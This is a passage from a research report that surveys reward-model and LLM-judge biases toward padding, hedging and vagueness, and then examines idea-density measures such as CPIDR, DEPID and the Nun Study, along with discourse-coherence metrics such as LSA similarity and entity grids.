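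Zhou and colleagues also tested superficial precision by adding figures and technical terms to the worse answer. This overturned 18.3 per cent of the older Skywork model's correct verdicts and about 8 per cent of its successors'. The older model is also one of those that preferred vague answers about research. A simple preference for vagueness therefore doesn't explain both results, and the model may favour vagueness in one setting and superficial precision in another.

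Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can leave it biased against them. Fein and colleagues had five reward models, including some near the top of public rankings, choose between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The right answer came in two versions, one of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477, while the wrong answer had about 184. An unbiased model would choose the right answer equally often in either version. The older model chose it more often when it was padded, but several newer ones chose it less often, sometimes preferring a wrong answer of normal length to a padded right one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

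*BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 real pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people rejected the longer answer, even though it had at least as much formatting as the shorter one. Because the answers aren't rewritten, there is no risk that rewriting changes their content. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test can detect a bias towards longer answers but not a bias against them.

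Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the right answer was hedged this way, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. The hedge adds no facts about the question, but it helps the reader judge how far to trust the answer, so it isn't padding. A reward model that penalises hedges whether or not the answer is right would discourage useful information along with filler.

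### Newer LLM judges

The clearest change since 2024 is in how LLM judges treat padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one answer with redundant sentences, under instructions to add no new information. One padded answer about the price of a pen adds "interestingly enough" and ends by repeating that the pen costs a dollar. The table shows how much padding an answer changed its share of verdicts, in percentage points.

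| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding wherever it appeared, while all five judges from 2026 penalized it. The first column shows little change for the newer judges because they already rejected nearly all the worse answers, so padding could hardly make them reject more. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added the test in the second column. An earlier version of the benchmark padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalized padding simply looked accurate.

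Lukassen and colleagues count the second column as a bias because the judges sometimes stopped preferring the better answer, and the prompt had told them to ignore length. But the answers were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces, so a reader might reasonably prefer a plain answer to a slightly clearer but padded one. The judges penalized filler, which is good news for anyone worried about fluent but empty answers.

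The prompt may explain part of the contrast with Bharadwaj and colleagues, who asked their judges only which answer was better. GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. It leaned slightly against padding on the better answer here, but in the earlier study it was one of a group of judges that chose longer answers more often than people did. The prompt can't explain the differences within the table, because every judge received the same one. The type of padding also differs between the studies. Sentences that only repeat earlier parts of an answer are probably easier to recognise than the mixture of filler and detail that GPT-4o produced when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked it to lengthen an answer.

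The change has not reached every kind of judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheap models that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Most leaned against padding when it was added to the better answer, but only three did so strongly enough to count as biased, and one, Clef Flash, favoured the padded answer in both tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and Gemini judges favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer answer was in fact more complete, all five judges in the study chose it 88 to 100 per cent of the time, so even those that preferred unpadded answers could recognise useful extra length. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found a significant verbosity bias in models that judge spoken answers.

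*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a much larger study, tested 21 judges, including several of the best models of early 2026, and correlated their verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. No correlation was above about 0.01, which makes a crude preference for length unlikely in that setting. But the result doesn't show how the judges treat padding, because these were ordinary answers, in which extra length can be either detail or filler. A judge that rewarded detail and punished filler could have a correlation near zero, and so could one that ignored both.

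Disagreements with people are more informative, though they also need a baseline. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times. In 248 of those cases (59 per cent), it chose a long answer where people had chosen a concise one, which suggests a modest lean towards length. But if people had chosen the concise answer in most of the pairs, a judge that made its mistakes at random would also show such a lean.

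Padding seems to be less of a problem when an LLM scores a single answer, at least in one case. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based system for scoring written responses and found that padding a response by rephrasing the question, or by stating which skill the question assessed, did not raise its score. Off-topic responses often got the lowest possible score.

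### Vague answers and LLM judges

There is less evidence on vagueness than on padding, and much of it concerns GPT-4o. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had GPT-4o mark several models' answers to a Polish legal examination, using the marking criteria and the correct analysis. GPT-4o's marks for style and language were similar to those of a human examining committee, but it rated the legal reasoning much more highly than the committee did and overlooked many weaknesses the committee had found. It also failed to separate the much better answers from the much worse ones. The weaknesses included legal and logical errors as well as any vagueness, so this is evidence that GPT-4o had trouble assessing substance in general.

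In ordinary comparisons, LLM judges tend to prefer the more specific answer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how well various attributes predict which answer a judge will choose. Assertiveness predicted the choice 64.9 per cent of the time, specificity 64.1 per cent and verbosity 58.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Specific answers are often also longer, more confident and more accurate, so these figures don't show which attribute the judges responded to.

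*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) comes closer to directly testing whether LLM judges prefer vagueness. It presents a method that makes an answer more general where specific claims risk being wrong. A panel of three LLM judges compared 100 original answers with their less specific versions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the less specific version 58 times and the original 21 times, and called the rest ties. A human who annotated 30 of the pairs agreed with the panel on 25.

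The apparent strong preference for vagueness depended on which model had written the original. For four open-weight models, the less specific version won at least 70 per cent of non-tied comparisons. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, it won 3 and lost 12. The paper suggests that in many of those losses the two versions were about equally correct, and the original kept more specific information or covered the question more fully. With only 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, this is tentative, but the results are consistent with the judges sensibly preferring detail when it was right and giving it up when it was likely to be wrong.

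## Idea density: how it is computed and what it tracks

Idea density is the number of ideas, or propositions, per word. Fixed rules determine what counts as a proposition, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Reward models and LLM judges, by contrast, learn from examples what a good answer looks like, and newer ones treat padding quite differently from older ones. Padding should lower idea density if the added words contain no propositions under the rules.

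### Kintsch's propositions

In the early 1970s the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed that readers take in and remember a text as a list of propositions. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) defines a proposition as a predicate, which names a relation or a property, and one or more arguments, which are the things the predicate applies to. An argument can itself be a proposition. Predicates appear in the text as verbs, adjectives, adverbs and connectives.

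The usual example is the sentence "The old gray mare has a very large nose", which contains five propositions. "Has" supplies one about the mare and the nose. "Old" and "gray" each supply one about the mare, and "large" supplies one about the nose. "Very" supplies the fifth, and its argument is the proposition that the nose is large.

Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues (2008) point out in *Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging* that each of these could be true or false separately. For example, the nose could be large but not very large. Sirts and colleagues turn each proposition into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the mare old?", which is a handy way to check a count. The sentence has five propositions and nine words, so its idea density is 5/9, or 0.56. Some researchers instead give the number of ideas per ten words, which is 5.6 here.

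Most counts follow a manual that Turner and Greene wrote at the University of Colorado in 1977. The manual defines three types of proposition. Predications consist of a verb and whatever it relates, so "the mare has a nose" counts as one proposition. Modifications are descriptions, quantities and negations. Connections join propositions with words such as "because" and "and".

The manual leaves out most information about tense and modality, so "Steve eats chocolate cake" and "Steve was to have eaten chocolate cake" contain the same propositions. It also doesn't count common nouns as propositions. Logicians treat "dog" as a property of an animal, just like "brown", but Kintsch's system treats it as a label for the thing under discussion, much like the name Snoopy. Brown and colleagues conclude that idea density measures how far a speaker is making assertions "rather than just referring to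 entities". That is a reasonable thing to measure, but nouns supply much of what makes an answer specific.

Idea density gives every proposition equal weight, even those a reader would discard at once. According to Kintsch and van Dijk, readers reduce a text's propositions to a gist. They delete details that nothing later depends on, replace several propositions with a more general one, and infer larger events from their parts, as when they infer shopping from paying. The reader's goals determine which propositions are relevant. People recall the most important propositions, those at the top of a text's structure, two or three times as often as the others.

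Counts differ even for the sentence about the mare. Sirts and colleagues list the same five questions but give its density as 6/9. This is probably because their table shows the verb's proposition as two grammatical links, from "has" to "mare" and from "has" to "nose", and counting links gives six.

In *Propositional density*, Harrag, Sabil and colleagues (2024) compare two 16-word sentences about a farmer. In the first, he grows wheat diligently in a field and wears a blue hat, which they count as six propositions (a density of 0.375). In the second, he is weary, battles drought, plants wheat, seeks help and prays for rain while wearing his hat, which they count as nine (0.563). A hand count using the part-of-speech rules described below gives only eight for the second sentence. The example still shows why the measure is appealing, because the denser sentence tells the reader more about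 the farmer.

### Counting by part of speech

Counting propositions by hand is slow, so Brown and colleagues wrote a program called the Computerized Propositional Idea Density Rater, or CPIDR (pronounced "spider"). It makes no attempt to work out what a sentence means. Instead it exploits the fact that Kintsch's predicates mostly belong to a few parts of speech:

1. A tagger, a program that identifies parts of speech, labels every word.
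2. CPIDR flags every verb, adjective, adverb, preposition, conjunction and numeral as a proposition. It also flags possessives, question words and determiners such as "this" and "the".
3. Correction rules remove flags that don't correspond to a separate proposition.
4. CPIDR divides the remaining flags by the number of words.

Version 3.2 of the program has 37 rules, including those that do the flagging. Seven of the 37 apply only to transcripts of speech. In a poster about the program, Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues work through the sentence "I called my dad because I was scared". The preliminary count is five ideas: "called", "my", "because", "was" and "scared". A correction then removes "was", because a form of "to be" before an adjective adds nothing to it. That leaves four ideas in eight words, an idea density of 0.5.

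Other corrections exclude "a", "an" and "the" from the count, and count "either ... or" once. Several count a complicated verb, such as "may have been singing", as one proposition. "May not have been singing" counts as two because the negation is a separate proposition.

These rules can treat equivalent hedges differently. "Insulation may cut bills" has one idea in four words, because "may" doesn't count as an idea. "Insulation possibly cuts bills" has two ideas in the same number of words, because the adverb "possibly" counts as one. A hand count therefore gives the second sentence twice the density of the first, although a reader learns the same from both.

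CPIDR's one feature aimed at empty language is an optional speech mode, which stops most repeated words from counting as new ideas but keeps them in the word count, so repetition lowers the density. It also rejects fillers such as "you know". Polite formulas still count as ideas. The *CPIDR® 5.1 User Manual* (Covington, 2012) demonstrates the program on a nine-word sentence thanking users for their support, in which it flags four ideas: "of", "thank", "for" and "your". The resulting density of 0.44 is about the same as that of a Bloomberg News report on the American economy that appears later in this section.

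Some of CPIDR's mistakes come from its part-of-speech tagger. In "Jimmy ate an orange and a banana", the tagger labels "orange" as an adjective, which adds an idea to the count. Other differences from Turner and Greene's counts are matters of judgement. CPIDR counts "come to Boston" as two ideas, like "sing in Boston", while Turner and Greene did not count "to" in some similar sentences.

The largest disagreement in Covington's manual concerns nouns that modify other nouns. For "The fine-quality wool of the Merino sheep causes their popularity", version 3 of CPIDR counts three ideas, version 5 counts four and Turner and Greene counted five. With "fine-quality" as one word, the densities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Covington thinks most readers who know the term take "Merino sheep" as a single compound word, which is plausible. But informative writing contains many such pairs, including "loft insulation"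 and "gas bill", and CPIDR tends not to count the modifiers as ideas.

### Counting grammatical links

Sirts and colleagues built another counter, DEPID, which uses a parser to analyse sentence structure. The parser links each word to the word it depends on, such as "old" to "mare". DEPID then counts the links of the types that usually express a proposition.

Links make repetition easier to identify because they show what a word applies to. If a speaker mentions "the old mare" twice, a program can count the pair once and still count "the old barn" as new. A variant called DEPID-R leaves out repeated ideas, which brings the count closer to substance. But matching pairs of words can't detect every repetition. "The elderly horse" would presumably count as a new idea even if it referred to the same mare.

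### How well the counts agree

One advantage of a program over human counters is that the same version always gives the same sentence the same score. Scores can differ between versions, so Covington's manual asks researchers to report exactly which one they used. People have since written their own programs. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), for example, adapts CPIDR's approach to a newer tagger and counts main verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions. It leaves out numerals and possessives, so its scores aren't directly comparable with CPIDR's.

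Brown and colleagues tested CPIDR on 80 speech samples in which volunteers recalled what they were doing on the morning of 11 September 2001. Two trained coders jointly counted the propositions in the last ten sentences of each sample, and CPIDR's counts correlated with theirs at 0.97. Agreement among five raters working separately on ten samples had been only 0.82, which Brown and colleagues take as a sign that the program is at least as good as a human. The comparison favors CPIDR somewhat, because a count agreed on by two coders should contain fewer errors than one person's count.

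A more serious problem is that these correlations are between numbers of propositions, not densities. Longer samples contain more propositions, so two sets of counts can correlate closely just because both rise with length. In an invented example, people find 45 propositions in a 100-word text and 200 in a 400-word text, while a program finds 50 and 190. Both counts are much higher for the longer text. But the longer text is denser by the people's counts (0.50 against 0.45) and less dense by the program's (0.475 against 0.50).

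CPIDR's counts were also about 5 per cent higher than the coders'. This matters less, since raising every density by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking.

Two other studies give more direct evidence of reliability. Snowdon, Kemper and colleagues (1996), in *Linguistic Ability in Early Life and Cognitive Function and Alzheimer's Disease*, had two people score the density of ten short autobiographies by hand, and their scores correlated at 0.88. Marckx, Verhoeven and Daelemans (2018), in *The Claus Case*, wrote a similar program for Dutch and compared its output word by word with a manual annotation. In 3,915 words from novels, 97.0 per cent of the propositions it flagged were correct, and it found 96.2 per cent of those in the manual annotation. Most of its errors came from incorrect part-of-speech tags. The person who wrote the program also did the annotation, so the test shows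 that the program follows that person's rules, but not that another expert would apply them.

Counting is thus reliable enough for many purposes, at least on texts that aren't very short. But even with perfect counting, CPIDR's scores would be of limited use for checking chatbot answers unless a higher density meant more substance.

### Density as reading load

The best evidence that idea density measures anything comes from experiments like those in which Kintsch first used it. Harrag and colleagues report that people take longer to read a text and recall less of it when researchers add propositions without changing the number of words. Because the experimenters choose the density, any tendency for dense texts to cover difficult subjects can't explain the result. Dense sentences slow older readers more than younger ones, and the extra time is related to their working memory capacity.

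In these experiments, high density makes more work for the reader. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) accordingly starts from the expectation that more readable texts have lower density. It computes density with CPIDR and examines how well various measures predict the benefit of simplifying a text. Shaib and colleagues also used propositional idea density in their study of AI "slop", but interpreted higher values as more information. The two interpretations are compatible when the extra propositions are useful, as with the farmer's drought, but conflict when they are padding, because the reader then does more work without learning anything useful.

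In *Idea Density* (2009), Michael Covington, who helped write CPIDR, tried using it to sort documents by intended reader. He collected 14 texts about inflation and American monetary policy, ten from a web search and four by chairmen of the Federal Reserve. Their densities ranged from 0.434 for a Bloomberg News report to 0.533 for a speech by Alan Greenspan. All the news reports and introductory articles were below 0.5, and all the technical documents, written for experienced economic decision-makers, were above it, while research papers fell on both sides.

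Density had a correlation of 0.36 with a standard readability formula, which could easily be chance in 14 documents, and close to zero with variety of vocabulary. It was therefore not just a stand-in for long words and sentences. Covington suggests that readers who already know a subject can take in more ideas per word, and that density therefore indirectly measures how much knowledge a text assumes.

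The idea is promising, but the test was small. Covington categorized the documents informally, and four of the five technical ones came from two people, Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. The result might reflect how central bankers speak as much as how people write for experts.

Covington's two sample sentences also show that expertise and density are different from substance. The high-density example, from Greenspan's speech, is a general claim that investors see less risk in familiar environments than in comparable but distant ones. The words "objectively", "comparable", "far", "distant" and two uses of "familiar" all count toward its score. The low-density example, from Bloomberg, reports that a longer factory working week made the biggest positive contribution to July's leading indicators, adding 0.12 percentage point. By a hand count, Greenspan's sentence scores a little under 0.6 and Bloomberg's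 about 0.4, but a reader who wanted to know what happened to the economy in July would learn more from Bloomberg's.

### The nuns' autobiographies

Idea density is well known largely because of the Nun Study, a long-running study of ageing among American Catholic sisters. In the 1930s, young women about to take their vows each wrote an account of their life on a single sheet of paper. Nearly six decades later, Snowdon and colleagues found 93 of these accounts. The sisters who wrote them were still alive when the study began and had agreed to take regular cognitive tests and donate their brains. A coder who didn't know how the sisters had fared scored the last ten sentences of each account.

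Sisters in the lowest third for idea density did worse on all seven cognitive tests. Their odds of a poor result on a general test of mental functioning were about 32 times those of the other sisters, though the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 258. The pattern was similar among 85 sisters who had all gone to college and worked as teachers, so differences in education are unlikely to explain it.

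Fourteen of the 93 sisters had died, and examination of their brains confirmed Alzheimer's disease in five. All five had written low-density accounts, and none of the other nine had. When Snowdon and colleagues added 11 sisters from other convents, nine of the ten with the disease had written low-density accounts, compared with two of the 15 without it. In *Linguistic Ability in Early Life and the Neuropathology of Alzheimer's Disease*, Snowdon, Greiner and Markesbery later studied 74 sisters who had died. Sisters with lower density in youth tended to have more of the protein tangles typical of Alzheimer's disease in the frontal lobe (a correlation of −0.59). Density was not consistently related to damage from strokes, which makes a link with general ill health less likely.

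The larger study also shows how much density can vary for other reasons. In the Milwaukee convent, sisters with the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease averaged 5.5 ideas per ten words, and those without averaged 7.1. In the Baltimore convent, the averages were 4.3 and 5.2. Sisters in Milwaukee who had the disease therefore wrote denser accounts, on average, than sisters in Baltimore who didn't. Comparisons within a convent could still be informative, but a score of 5.5 means little unless we know what is normal for that group and task. A fixed density threshold for chatbot answers would have the same problem.

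Later studies partly support the link with Alzheimer's disease. Marckx and colleagues summarise one that used CPIDR to score statements that 54 people wrote at an average age of about 22. The 18 who later developed Alzheimer's disease had significantly lower idea density than the 36 who didn't, but the gap was much smaller than among the nuns. Marckx and colleagues also compared novels by Hugo Claus, a Flemish writer who developed the disease, with those of Willem Elsschot, who is not known to have had it. Claus's early novels were not significantly less dense than Elsschot's. Elsschot's density rose over his career, while Claus's fell slightly. A comparison of two novelists can't settle whether the link holds, and these changes could have many causes.

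Whether the link holds matters little for measuring substance, though, because a measure can predict a writer's health decades later without indicating how much a reader learns from the text. Density seems to be a fairly stable characteristic of a writer. When 47 of the surviving sisters wrote new autobiographies in 1995, their scores correlated at 0.73 with those from the 1930s. Density was also related to years of education and to grammatical complexity. These findings suggest that it partly reflects facility with language, and a very fluent writer may still say little of substance.

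Snowdon and colleagues print sentences from the autobiographies of the sisters with the lowest and highest scores, with names and dates changed. The lowest-scoring sister's opening sentence gives the town and exact date of her birth and the church where she was baptised. It has seven ideas in 18 words, or 3.9 per ten words. The highest-scoring sister describes visits to Madison and Duluth, which increased her love for Notre Dame "because it was and is Notre Dame". That sentence scores 9.1. Its last clause is circular, but four of its seven words ("because", "was", "and" and "is") belong to parts of speech that CPIDR initially counts as ideas.

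Time's *The Nun Study* quotes another pair of samples, in which two nuns introduce their fathers. One of the lowest-scoring samples gives the father's name, the city and county in Ireland where he was born, his job as a sheet-metal worker and the town where he works. One of the highest-scoring begins by calling the father "an all-around man of trades", whose main occupation is carpentry. The first contains more checkable facts, but the second relates its facts to each other more, using "but" and a relative clause, and a coder counts those relations as ideas. Those relations may well reveal something about the writer's mind, but a reader who wanted to know about the father would learn more from the first sample.

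### Patients' empty speech

The speech of people with Alzheimer's disease is a harder test than their youthful writing, because clinicians have long described such speech as fluent but empty. A measure of substance should therefore score it lower than the speech of healthy people. But when Sirts and colleagues applied CPIDR to descriptions of a picture, patients averaged 0.518, higher than the 0.491 for healthy controls.

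This is less surprising given what CPIDR counts. A patient who can't find the noun for something in the picture can keep talking with verbs, adverbs and conjunctions, all of which raise the score. The missing noun would have added a word but no idea. Nicholas and colleagues found in the 1980s that people with Alzheimer's disease used many conjunctions and empty phrases. CPIDR counts most conjunctions as ideas, whether they connect two facts or just keep a sentence going.

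Sirts and colleagues eventually got the expected result, with a lower idea density for patients (0.168) than for controls (0.194). They got it by using DEPID-R, which leaves out repeated ideas, and by also excluding conjunctions used as filler, sentences with "I" or "you" as the subject, and sentences that a separate program classified as vague. These exclusions make sense for picture descriptions, where "I can't tell" and "Do you want me to go on?" don't describe the picture.

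The result is encouraging for detecting empty language, but it doesn't validate the plain ratio of ideas to words, because the exclusions, especially the one for vagueness, identified much of the emptiness. Some of the exclusions also wouldn't suit chatbot answers. Advice often addresses the reader as "you", so a program that dropped such sentences would discard "You can save 210 pounds a year by insulating the loft" along with the filler.

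Sirts and colleagues also tested whether the measures could help a classifier distinguish patients from healthy people. In free recall, where the speech had no set topic, propositional idea density achieved an F-score of 77.6, where 100 means no missed patients and no false alarms. Semantic idea density, which counts expected content items instead of propositions, scored 72.3. Adding features based on groups of related words raised the result to 84.8. On the picture descriptions, semantic idea density did better, as expected when everyone describes the same scene, and adding propositional density improved its score by only 1.7 points.

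The free-recall result shows that density helps identify who is ill. But a classifier could also do this if patients consistently had *higher* densities, by learning to associate a high score with illness. Good classification therefore doesn't establish that density measures informativeness, and the picture descriptions give us reason not to assume it does.

Psychosis research supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Rezaii and colleagues, whose listeners' ratings of meaning did not match CPIDR's scores, also compared people at risk of psychosis who later developed it with those who didn't. CPIDR scores averaged 0.561 in the first group and 0.574 in the second. The difference is in the expected direction and is about half a standard deviation, but with only 30 people it could be chance. Across the same 30 people, CPIDR scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with the researchers'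 own measure of semantic density, which was designed to capture poverty of content.

### Scoring the two example sentences

The two sentences about heating from the start of the report show how the counting rules treat substance. The table gives a hand count by CPIDR's rules, and the program's count might not match it exactly.

| Sentence | Words that count as ideas | Words that don't count | Density |
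|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | shaped, by, many, different, and, closely, connected, and, carefully, considering, often, deeply, important | fuel, costs, are, factors, them, is | 13/19 = 0.68 |
| Substantive | cut, the possessive in "house's", by, 210 | loft, insulation, the, gas, bill, pounds, a, year | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The substantive sentence has 12 words, not 14 as stated earlier. The empty sentence scores about twice as high because all of its padding counts, as do both uses of "and". Most of the words that make the substantive sentence useful add nothing to its score, because "loft", "insulation", "gas", "bill", "pounds" and "year" are nouns. The number 210 counts once, the same as "many".

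The ranking doesn't depend on the details of the rules. A human coder who followed Turner and Greene more closely would count "loft", "gas" and "fuel" as modifiers, as they did with "Merino", and would not count the "by" after a passive verb. That would raise the substantive sentence to 6/12, or 0.50, and leave the empty one at 0.68. The simpler count in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* widens the gap because it doesn't count numerals or possessives. Only "cut" and "by" would count in the substantive sentence, for a density of 0.17.

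Making the substantive sentence vaguer can even raise its score. "Something cut the house's gas bill by several pounds a year" omits the cause and exact size of the saving. It still has four ideas, because "several" counts as an idea, as "210" did, but it has one word fewer, so its density rises from 0.33 to 0.36.

The rules also take no account of the question, so they don't penalise irrelevant answers. Leaving out repeated ideas wouldn't remove the empty sentence, because it doesn't repeat itself. Of the exclusions Sirts and colleagues used, only the one for vague sentences is likely to remove it, and a program that can recognise vague sentences is useful even without a count of propositions.

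The two invented sentences show only that the counting rules allow an empty sentence to score well. They can't establish how often ranking by density gives the wrong order. Padding doesn't always consist of modifiers and connectives, and a substantive answer can contain plenty of both. An explanation of why insulation saves more in an old house than in a new one needs "because", "more" and "than", and the ideas these words add to the count would be real.

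### What the measure was built to do

The designers of idea density had a different purpose, so these results may be less damaging to it than they seem. Covington describes Kintsch's system as a theory of how the mind encodes information, not a theory of logic or knowledge. On that view, 0.68 may be a fair score for the sentence about fuel costs. Readers have to take in that the factors are many, that they are different, that they are connected and that the connection is close, even if none of this helps them with their heating bill. In Covington's terms, density is then the pace at which a text gives the reader material to process.

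Idea density also has a reasonable record as an indicator of a writer's language ability, whether or not the sentences are useful. A nun who wrote that her father was an all-around man of trades had to choose her words and connect her thoughts, and this may distinguish her from a nun who listed names and places. A language model can add an apt adjective or a subordinate clause without the effort that makes them revealing in a person, so density is a poor way to detect empty writing by a model.

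Not all of the wider claims came from later users, however. Brown and colleagues thought CPIDR was likely to be useful for judging how informative search engine results are. Covington took up a narrower version of this proposal in the experiment with the 14 documents, examining whom a document was written for rather than how much it contained. Density may be able to indicate a document's intended readers. A beginner who asks a chatbot about inflation could be better served by an answer with a density of 0.45 than by one with a density of 0.53, even if both contain the same facts.

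## Discourse coherence: how it is computed and why padding can score well

Idea density doesn't measure how the propositions in a text relate to each other, so shuffling an essay's sentences doesn't change its score. Other programs are designed to measure whether the ideas belong together.

*Cohesion* is the visible linking of sentences through repeated words, pronouns and connectives such as "because". *Coherence* is the fit of a text's parts into an understandable whole. *Automatic evaluation of aspects of document quality* (2004), an early description of a program called Coh-Metrix, defines coherence as the representation of the world that a text conveys. A text can have cohesion without coherence, or the reverse. "The boiler broke. Children wore coats indoors" has no linking word, but it is coherent because readers infer that the house was cold. "The boiler broke. A break can be restful.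 Rest is good for children" links each sentence to the next through related words, but the sentences don't form an understandable whole.

A program can count links directly. Coherence depends partly on what the reader knows, so a program can only estimate it from the text.

### Similarity between neighbouring sentences

The simplest estimate assumes that in a coherent text each sentence is close in meaning to the next. The standard reference for it is Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer (1998), in *The measurement of textual coherence with latent semantic analysis*. The calculation has four steps:

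1. Give every word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.
2. Average the vectors of the words in each sentence.
3. Compute the cosine between each sentence's vector and the next one's. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to 0 when the sentences are unrelated.
4. Average the cosines.

For a text of n sentences, S1 to Sn, this gives:

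coherence = [cos(S1, S2) + cos(S2, S3) + … + cos(Sn−1, Sn)] / (n − 1)

where cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Latent semantic analysis supplies the word vectors. It counts how often each word occurs in each of many passages, then compresses the table of counts, typically to between 100 and 300 dimensions. *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research* (Foltz, 1996) gives the example of two sentences about Colon harbour, one mentioning the USS Nashville and the other a warship. "Nashville" and "warship" get similar vectors because they appear with similar words, so sentences can match without sharing a word. Today a neural network usually turns the whole sentence into a vector, called a sentence embedding, which can reflect word order, but the last two steps stay the same.

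Foltz reports a test of the measure against readers' comprehension, using four versions of a text about heart disease that psychologists had written. The versions differed in whether they had stronger links between sentences (nouns in place of pronouns, and added explanation) and between paragraphs (headings and linking sentences). The average cosine was 0.177 for the version with neither, 0.205 and 0.210 for the versions with one, and 0.242 for the version with both. These averages accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in comprehension between the versions, while a count of shared words accounted for very little.

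That is a good result, but with only four data points it fails the usual two-sided test of significance, which would require about 90 per cent. The improvements also included headings and linking sentences, which would be padding elsewhere. Ware and Williams, for example, filled out their emptiest lectures partly with announcements of what was coming. The headings and linking sentences helped people read about heart disease because the text had content for them to introduce.

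### Why repetition scores highest

Two invented answers about heating show the difficulty.

> Repeating: "Insulating a loft lowers heating bills. Heating bills fall once a loft has insulation. With loft insulation, a home costs less to heat."
>
> Advancing: "Warm air rises, so a house with a bare loft loses heat through the roof. Enough mineral wool to cover the loft costs about 400 pounds. A household that saves 210 pounds a year gets its money back within two years."

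Suppose the cosines are 0.97 and 0.95 for the repeating answer, and 0.52 and 0.38 for the advancing one (all figures here are invented). The averages are 0.96 and 0.45, so the answer that makes the same point three times scores far higher than the one that builds an argument. An answer made of three unrelated facts might average 0.06. A high score can therefore mean either coherence or redundancy, and the better answer scores somewhere in the middle.

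A text that repeats one sentence word for word has a cosine of exactly 1 at every step, the highest possible score.

Padding can also raise the score of a good answer. If an extra sentence restates the price of the mineral wool, the advancing answer's cosines might become 0.52, 0.95 and 0.38, and its average would rise from 0.45 to 0.62. The average rises because the restatement is so similar to the sentence it repeats. Off-topic filler would lower it.

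Sentences that contradict each other can also be close, because they tend to share most of their words. John Wing's patient, who said that hospital and work were the same and then that they were not, would probably score well on this measure.

One remedy is to compare coherence scores with those of human writing instead of treating higher scores as better. *Not (yet) the whole story* (2024), which evaluates stories that models write about sequences of pictures, scores coherence as the average probability that each sentence follows the ones before it. It scores repetition separately, and it judges a model by how close its scores are to those of human stories. By that standard, 0.96 would count against the repeating answer if good human answers averaged 0.45. The right target would depend on the embedding model and the kind of text, so each use would need its own measurement.

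### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata, in *Modeling Local Coherence*, ignore similarity of meaning and track the people and things a text mentions. Their *entity grid* has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of the sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has another role and a dash if it is absent. Four of the 15 columns for their example, a six-sentence news summary about Microsoft's antitrust trial, look like this:

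| Sentence | Microsoft | Trial | Evidence | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X | – |
| 2 | O | – | – | X |
| 3 | S | – | O | – |
| 4 | S | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | S | X | – | – |

The program reads down each column and counts the transitions between neighbouring sentences. Fifteen columns with five steps each give 75 transitions. In six of them, a subject disappears from the next sentence, so that type of transition has a probability of 6/75, or 0.08. Four symbols allow 16 types of transition, and their probabilities form a profile of the text. A learning algorithm then finds the weights that best separate the profiles of coherent texts from those of incoherent ones.

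Barzilay and Lapata made incoherent texts by shuffling the sentences of real ones. Their full model, which also considered transitions across three sentences, ranked the original above the shuffled version in 87.2 per cent of pairs for news reports about earthquakes and 90.4 per cent for official reports of aviation accidents. Average similarity from latent semantic analysis scored 81.0 and 87.3 per cent, and guessing would score 50. When they trained the grid on earthquakes and tested it on accidents, accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent. The grid had learned a lot about how one kind of report is written, so a version trained on news might not assess a chatbot's advice well.

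Repetition is also a problem for entity grids. The accident reports repeat words such as "pilot" and "airplane" so often that simple grids, which record only whether an entity is present, look much the same before and after shuffling. The full grid also discards the entities' names. "Insulation matters. Insulation supports comfort. Insulation plays a role" gives insulation a column of S, S, S. Three sentences on what insulation costs, what it saves and which pipes it protects would give it the same column. The other columns would be similar too, since "comfort", "role" and "pipes" would each get one entry. Barzilay and Lapata expect a coherent text to have some full columns and many nearly empty ones, and both versions roughly fit that pattern.

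### Batteries of cohesion measures

Coh-Metrix and the Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Cohesion (TAACO) compute many separate figures instead of using one definition of coherence. These include the frequency of different connectives, the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences and paragraphs, and the similarity scores described above. Researchers then look for the figures that predict human ratings. *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* (2026) notes that many studies use TAACO to evaluate the coherence of essays or novels.

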